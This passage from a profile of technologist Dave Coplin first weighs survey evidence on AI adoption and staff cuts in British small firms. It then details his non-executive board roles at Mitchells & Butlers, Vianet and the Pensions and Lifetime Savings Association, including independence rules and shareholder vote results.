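*AI Adoption and Workforce Change in SMEs*, by Bharier, Etheridge and Morais, uses a British Chambers of Commerce survey of small and medium-sized firms from early 2026. More than half of the firms were using AI, up from around a third in 2025. Most users had general tools such as ChatGPT or Copilot, while around one in ten firms had adopted bespoke AI made for their own needs. About a fifth of the bespoke users said AI had led them to reduce staff.

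That fifth is only about 2% of all the firms surveyed, and most bespoke users did not report cuts, which is encouraging for Coplin. But Bharier and colleagues also found that bespoke users were roughly three times more likely to have restructured people's jobs. These firms are the closest to following his advice, since they have gone beyond adding a chatbot to existing work. If redesigning work around AI often means employing fewer people, choosing effectiveness over efficiency will not necessarily protect jobs. The survey shows only that bespoke AI and staff cuts tend to go together, not that one causes the other. Firms that already planned to shrink may have been keener to buy such systems.

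AI's rapid spread also makes Coplin's older worry that fear would hold it back less convincing. People may still distrust the technology, but their employers have adopted it anyway.

Cuts to existing staff may also be only part of the effect, because a company can end up with fewer people by not hiring. An experienced analyst with good AI tools may do more and better work, for example, and the company may then decide not to recruit a junior. "Humans plus machines" could therefore accurately describe life inside a company and still be misleading about the job market. Coplin's talks are mainly for the managers and staff of existing organisations, who are more likely to see the analyst's gain than the loss to the person who would have been hired.

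Someone who shares Coplin's view could reply that AI may not be the real cause of the cuts reported in the survey. The figure depends on firms' own explanations, and a manager may find it easier to blame new software than weak sales.

They could also say that new kinds of work take time to appear. *Quantum Leap* quotes the futurist Roy Amara's law that people overestimate a technology's effects in the short run and underestimate them in the long run. Few people in 1992 could have predicted the jobs the web would create. But the law applies to harmful effects as well as good ones, so it gives no reason to expect that new jobs will outnumber lost ones.

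The reply closest to Coplin's argument is that companies are cutting jobs because they have chosen efficiency, the mistake he warns against. This may be true of many of them, and it would support his advice. But he would have to give up his forecast, because AI would still replace workers wherever managers prefer lower costs. He would then need evidence that companies using AI to attempt more ambitious work do better than competitors using it to cut staff, and he has published none.

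## Which boards has Coplin served on, and in what role?

Coplin has been a non-executive director of three organisations. He joined the boards of the pub and restaurant company Mitchells & Butlers in 2016, the data company Vianet in 2018, and the Pensions and Lifetime Savings Association (PLSA) in 2020. All three wanted his knowledge of technology, and Mitchells & Butlers also appointed him to represent its staff in the boardroom.

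### What a non-executive director does

Executive directors manage a company from day to day. Non-executive directors are part-time board members who question the executives' plans, check the accounts and set the executives' pay. They can also replace the executives if the business does badly. In Britain both kinds of director sit on one board and have the same legal duties. The introduction to the UK Corporate Governance Code, the main set of standards for companies listed in London, calls this shared responsibility a success (reproduced in White & Case, 2024).

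A non-executive director is "independent" if they have no ties likely to sway their judgement. The Code lists warning signs, including recent employment at the company, a significant business relationship with it, family ties to its directors, a role representing a major shareholder, and more than nine years on the board.

None of these automatically disqualifies a director. The Code works by "comply or explain", so a company can depart from a recommendation if it gives its reasons. In its governance statement for that year, Mitchells & Butlers (2023) stressed that not every recommendation will suit every company. A board can therefore still call someone independent after nine years, but it has to explain why.

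### Mitchells & Butlers

Mitchells & Butlers runs pubs, bars and restaurants across the UK, including the Harvester, Toby Carvery and All Bar One chains. It is based in Birmingham and belongs to the FTSE 250, an index of medium-sized companies on the London Stock Exchange, according to Investegate's *Mitchells & Butlers (MAB) RNS Announcements*.

The company appointed Coplin as an independent non-executive director on 29 February 2016, while he still worked for Microsoft. The same day, he joined the audit committee, which oversees the accounts and the outside auditors; the nomination committee, which looks for new directors; and the remuneration committee, which sets executives' pay. Much of this work has little to do with technology, so Coplin took on a director's general duties as well as giving specialist advice.

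Mitchells & Butlers wanted Coplin for his understanding of technology, however. Its chairman, Bob Ivell, said this would help with digital marketing and with building the company's brands online. By 2018, when Vianet Group listed his experience, the description of his role had widened to include advising the pub company on technology in its operations as well as its brands.

Coplin later took on a second role, as the non-executive director nominated to represent the "workforce voice" at Mitchells & Butlers. The role comes from the Code, which since 2018 has asked boards to choose a way of hearing from their employees. Euronext (2024), which compares the Irish and UK codes, lists the options as a director appointed from the workforce, a formal advisory panel of staff, or a designated non-executive director. Mitchells & Butlers used the last of these. Coplin probably took the job between 2018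 and May 2021, when the company's *Board Changes* (2021) said he would "continue" in it.

The role suits Coplin, who wrote *Business Reimagined*, although the book's main remedy, flexible working, is of little use to a chef or a bartender. He is also not an employee. He can tell the board what employees think, but he is not accountable to them as a director they had elected would be.

### How shareholders have voted

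In the same 2021 announcement, the company reduced its board from twelve members to nine. The reduction followed a review by the Odyzean Group, shareholders who together owned most of the company and wanted a smaller board. The new board had a chairman, two executives, three directors representing Odyzean, and three independent directors, including Coplin.

Odyzean's majority affects how Coplin keeps his seat. A shareholder with more than half the votes could choose every director alone, including the independent directors meant to protect the other shareholders. The UK's listing rules therefore require an independent director of such a company to win two majorities, one among all shareholders and one that excludes the controlling shareholder.

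Coplin won both votes easily on 29 January 2026. Mitchells & Butlers' *Result of Annual General Meeting* (2026) reports that he received 97.08% of all votes and 92.14% of the votes from shareholders other than the controlling one. Of the 523,559,612 votes for him, 184,725,917 came from those other shareholders. The remaining 338,833,695 exactly match the controlling shareholder's holding, about 56.5% of the company. It had voted every share for Coplin, and all 15.8 million votes against him came from other investors, so the 92.14% is the better measure of what outside shareholders thought of him.

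The second majority lets outside investors embarrass the board and delay an independent director's appointment, but they can't block it if the controlling shareholder insists. If they reject a candidate, the company can propose the same person again about three to four months later, and a majority of all shareholders is then enough.

Mitchells & Butlers' *Result of Annual General Meeting* (2023 and 2024) allow a comparison with earlier votes. The table also includes the other two independent directors, Amanda Brown and Jane Moriarty.

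| Meeting | Coplin: all votes | Coplin: outside shareholders | Brown: outside shareholders | Moriarty: outside shareholders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | 95.40% | 86.76% | 99.77% | 86.57% |
| January 2024 | 97.97% | 94.47% | 94.01% | 94.37% |
| January 2026 | 97.08% | 92.14% | 94.17% | 57.97% |

The lowest of Coplin's three results was in 2023, but it probably had little to do with him. Moriarty lost almost exactly the same number of votes, while Brown, standing for the first time, lost hardly any. At the same meeting, 21.5% of all votes went against the report on directors' pay. Some investors may have been punishing the directors who were on the board when the company made those pay decisions.

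### Nine years on the board

Coplin completed nine years at the end of February 2025, so the 2026 vote came eleven months after he passed the Code's limit. The limit exists because a director may find it harder to challenge people they have worked with for a long time. That concern applies fairly directly here, because Ivell, who welcomed Coplin to the board in 2016, was still chairman in January 2026. A long-serving director also has advantages, such as knowing the business well and remembering what earlier managers promised.

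Coplin had to win the second majority in 2026, which only independent directors need, so Mitchells & Butlers still classed him as independent. The company commented on two other results after the meeting. After 20.36% of all votes opposed Ivell's re-election, it referred shareholders to the explanation in its 2025 annual report. After 42.03% of outside votes opposed Moriarty's, it said it would continue its discussions with shareholders. It did not comment on Coplin's result. The Code asks companies to respond when at least 20% of votes go against the board's recommendation, and the opposition to him was well below that.

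Comparing Coplin's results with Brown's gives a rough idea of how much his nine years on the board affected his vote. In 2024, Brown had about 0.9 million more votes against her than Coplin did. In 2026, Coplin had about 4.1 million more against him than Brown did, a gap of roughly 2% of the votes that outside shareholders cast. Brown had been on the board for far less time, so some of this change could be due to investors who vote against any independent director after nine years. The effect was small, and most outside shareholders were evidently content for Coplin to stay.

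The company also had a practical reason to keep calling him independent. The Code recommends that independent directors make up at least half of the board, not counting the chair. In 2026 Mitchells & Butlers had three out of eight, one fewer than recommended, and without Coplin it would have had two. A company of its size should also have at least three independent directors on both its audit and remuneration committees, so it needed all three. It could have solved the problem by recruiting someone new, but reclassifying Coplin would have immediately left the board further short of the Code's recommendations.

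None of this shows that he had stopped being independent in practice. Outsiders cannot see whether a director argues with the chairman in private, so the Code relies on signs such as length of service.

Mitchells & Butlers' finance director, Tim Jones, was due to retire in July 2026, according to the company's *Directorate change* (2026). There is no known report of Coplin leaving, and he was probably still on the board in December 2026, more than ten years after joining.

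### Vianet

Vianet collects data from machines and sells it to the businesses that own them. It started with beer monitoring, using sensors to measure the flow of drink in pubs, and later moved into vending and coffee machines. A device in a vending machine, for example, can report sales and take contactless payments. When Coplin joined, about 250,000 machines were sending Vianet data every day.

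Vianet appointed Coplin as a non-executive director from 1 April 2018, about six months after he left Microsoft. It wanted his advice on "big data" and the Internet of Things (everyday machines that send and receive data online). Its chairman, James Dickson, said it was a credit to Vianet that "someone of Dave's standing" had chosen to join. Vianet seems to have wanted his reputation, which can help a small company, as well as his advice.

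Vianet's customers include pub companies, and Coplin was already a director of one, Mitchells & Butlers. If Mitchells & Butlers spent heavily with Vianet, his two seats could create a conflict of interest and count against his independence. As the listing rules required, Mitchells & Butlers disclosed the new post in *Change to Director's Details* (2018), on the day Vianet announced it. Neither company's announcement mentions any business between them. If there was any, the usual solution would be for Coplin to stay out of decisions about it.

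Vianet's shareholders reappointed him to the board at the annual meeting on 7 July 2026, with 99.35% of the votes (Vianet, 2026). By then the company described itself as a provider of "AI-enabled business intelligence". Its software for bars covered stock-taking as well as draught beer, and it was expanding in the United States. The growing emphasis on AI fits Coplin's interests but is weak evidence of his influence, because many data companies changed their descriptions in the same way during those years.

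Coplin will complete nine years at Vianet in spring 2027. His independence may be a less pressing question there, because Vianet's shares trade on AIM, the London Stock Exchange's market for smaller companies, where companies can choose a different governance code. Vianet's 2018 announcement called him simply a "Non-Executive Director". The description of him as independent at both companies comes from the biography the PLSA printed in 2020.

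### The Pensions and Lifetime Savings Association

The PLSA represents workplace pension schemes, lobbies the government for them, and runs events and training. In 2020 it said its members provided a retirement income to 30 million people and invested £1.3 trillion.

The PLSA announced Coplin's appointment in October 2020 for an initial three-year term, subject to a vote at its annual meeting on 3 November. It said he would bring experience of digital technology, which it called vital "in a post-Covid world". Coplin said he wanted to think through how technology could "augment and extend" the association's work, applying his usual argument about people and machines to a trade body.

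Coplin joined the PLSA board as an "independent" director, which here meant that he came from outside the association's membership. The PLSA has no shares, and the likely risk is that its board will come entirely from the pensions industry. Carol Young, who joined with him, was a "member" director and ran pay and pensions at the bank NatWest. Coplin replaced John Dembitz, the first independent director under the association's new rules.

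The PLSA (2023) described the board's job as setting strategy, allocating money, reviewing the finances, and checking how well the lobbying, events and training were working. A separate policy board decided what the association should say about pensions. Coplin's seat therefore gave him a say in how the PLSA was run, but is not evidence that he shaped its position on pension law.

His first term was due to end in autumn 2023, but he stayed longer. The PLSA's announcement of board changes that September named one departing director, who was not Coplin. Companies House also listed him as an active director alongside someone who joined on 4 November 2024. A second three-year term would have lasted until autumn 2026, and it is unclear whether he left then or is still on the board.
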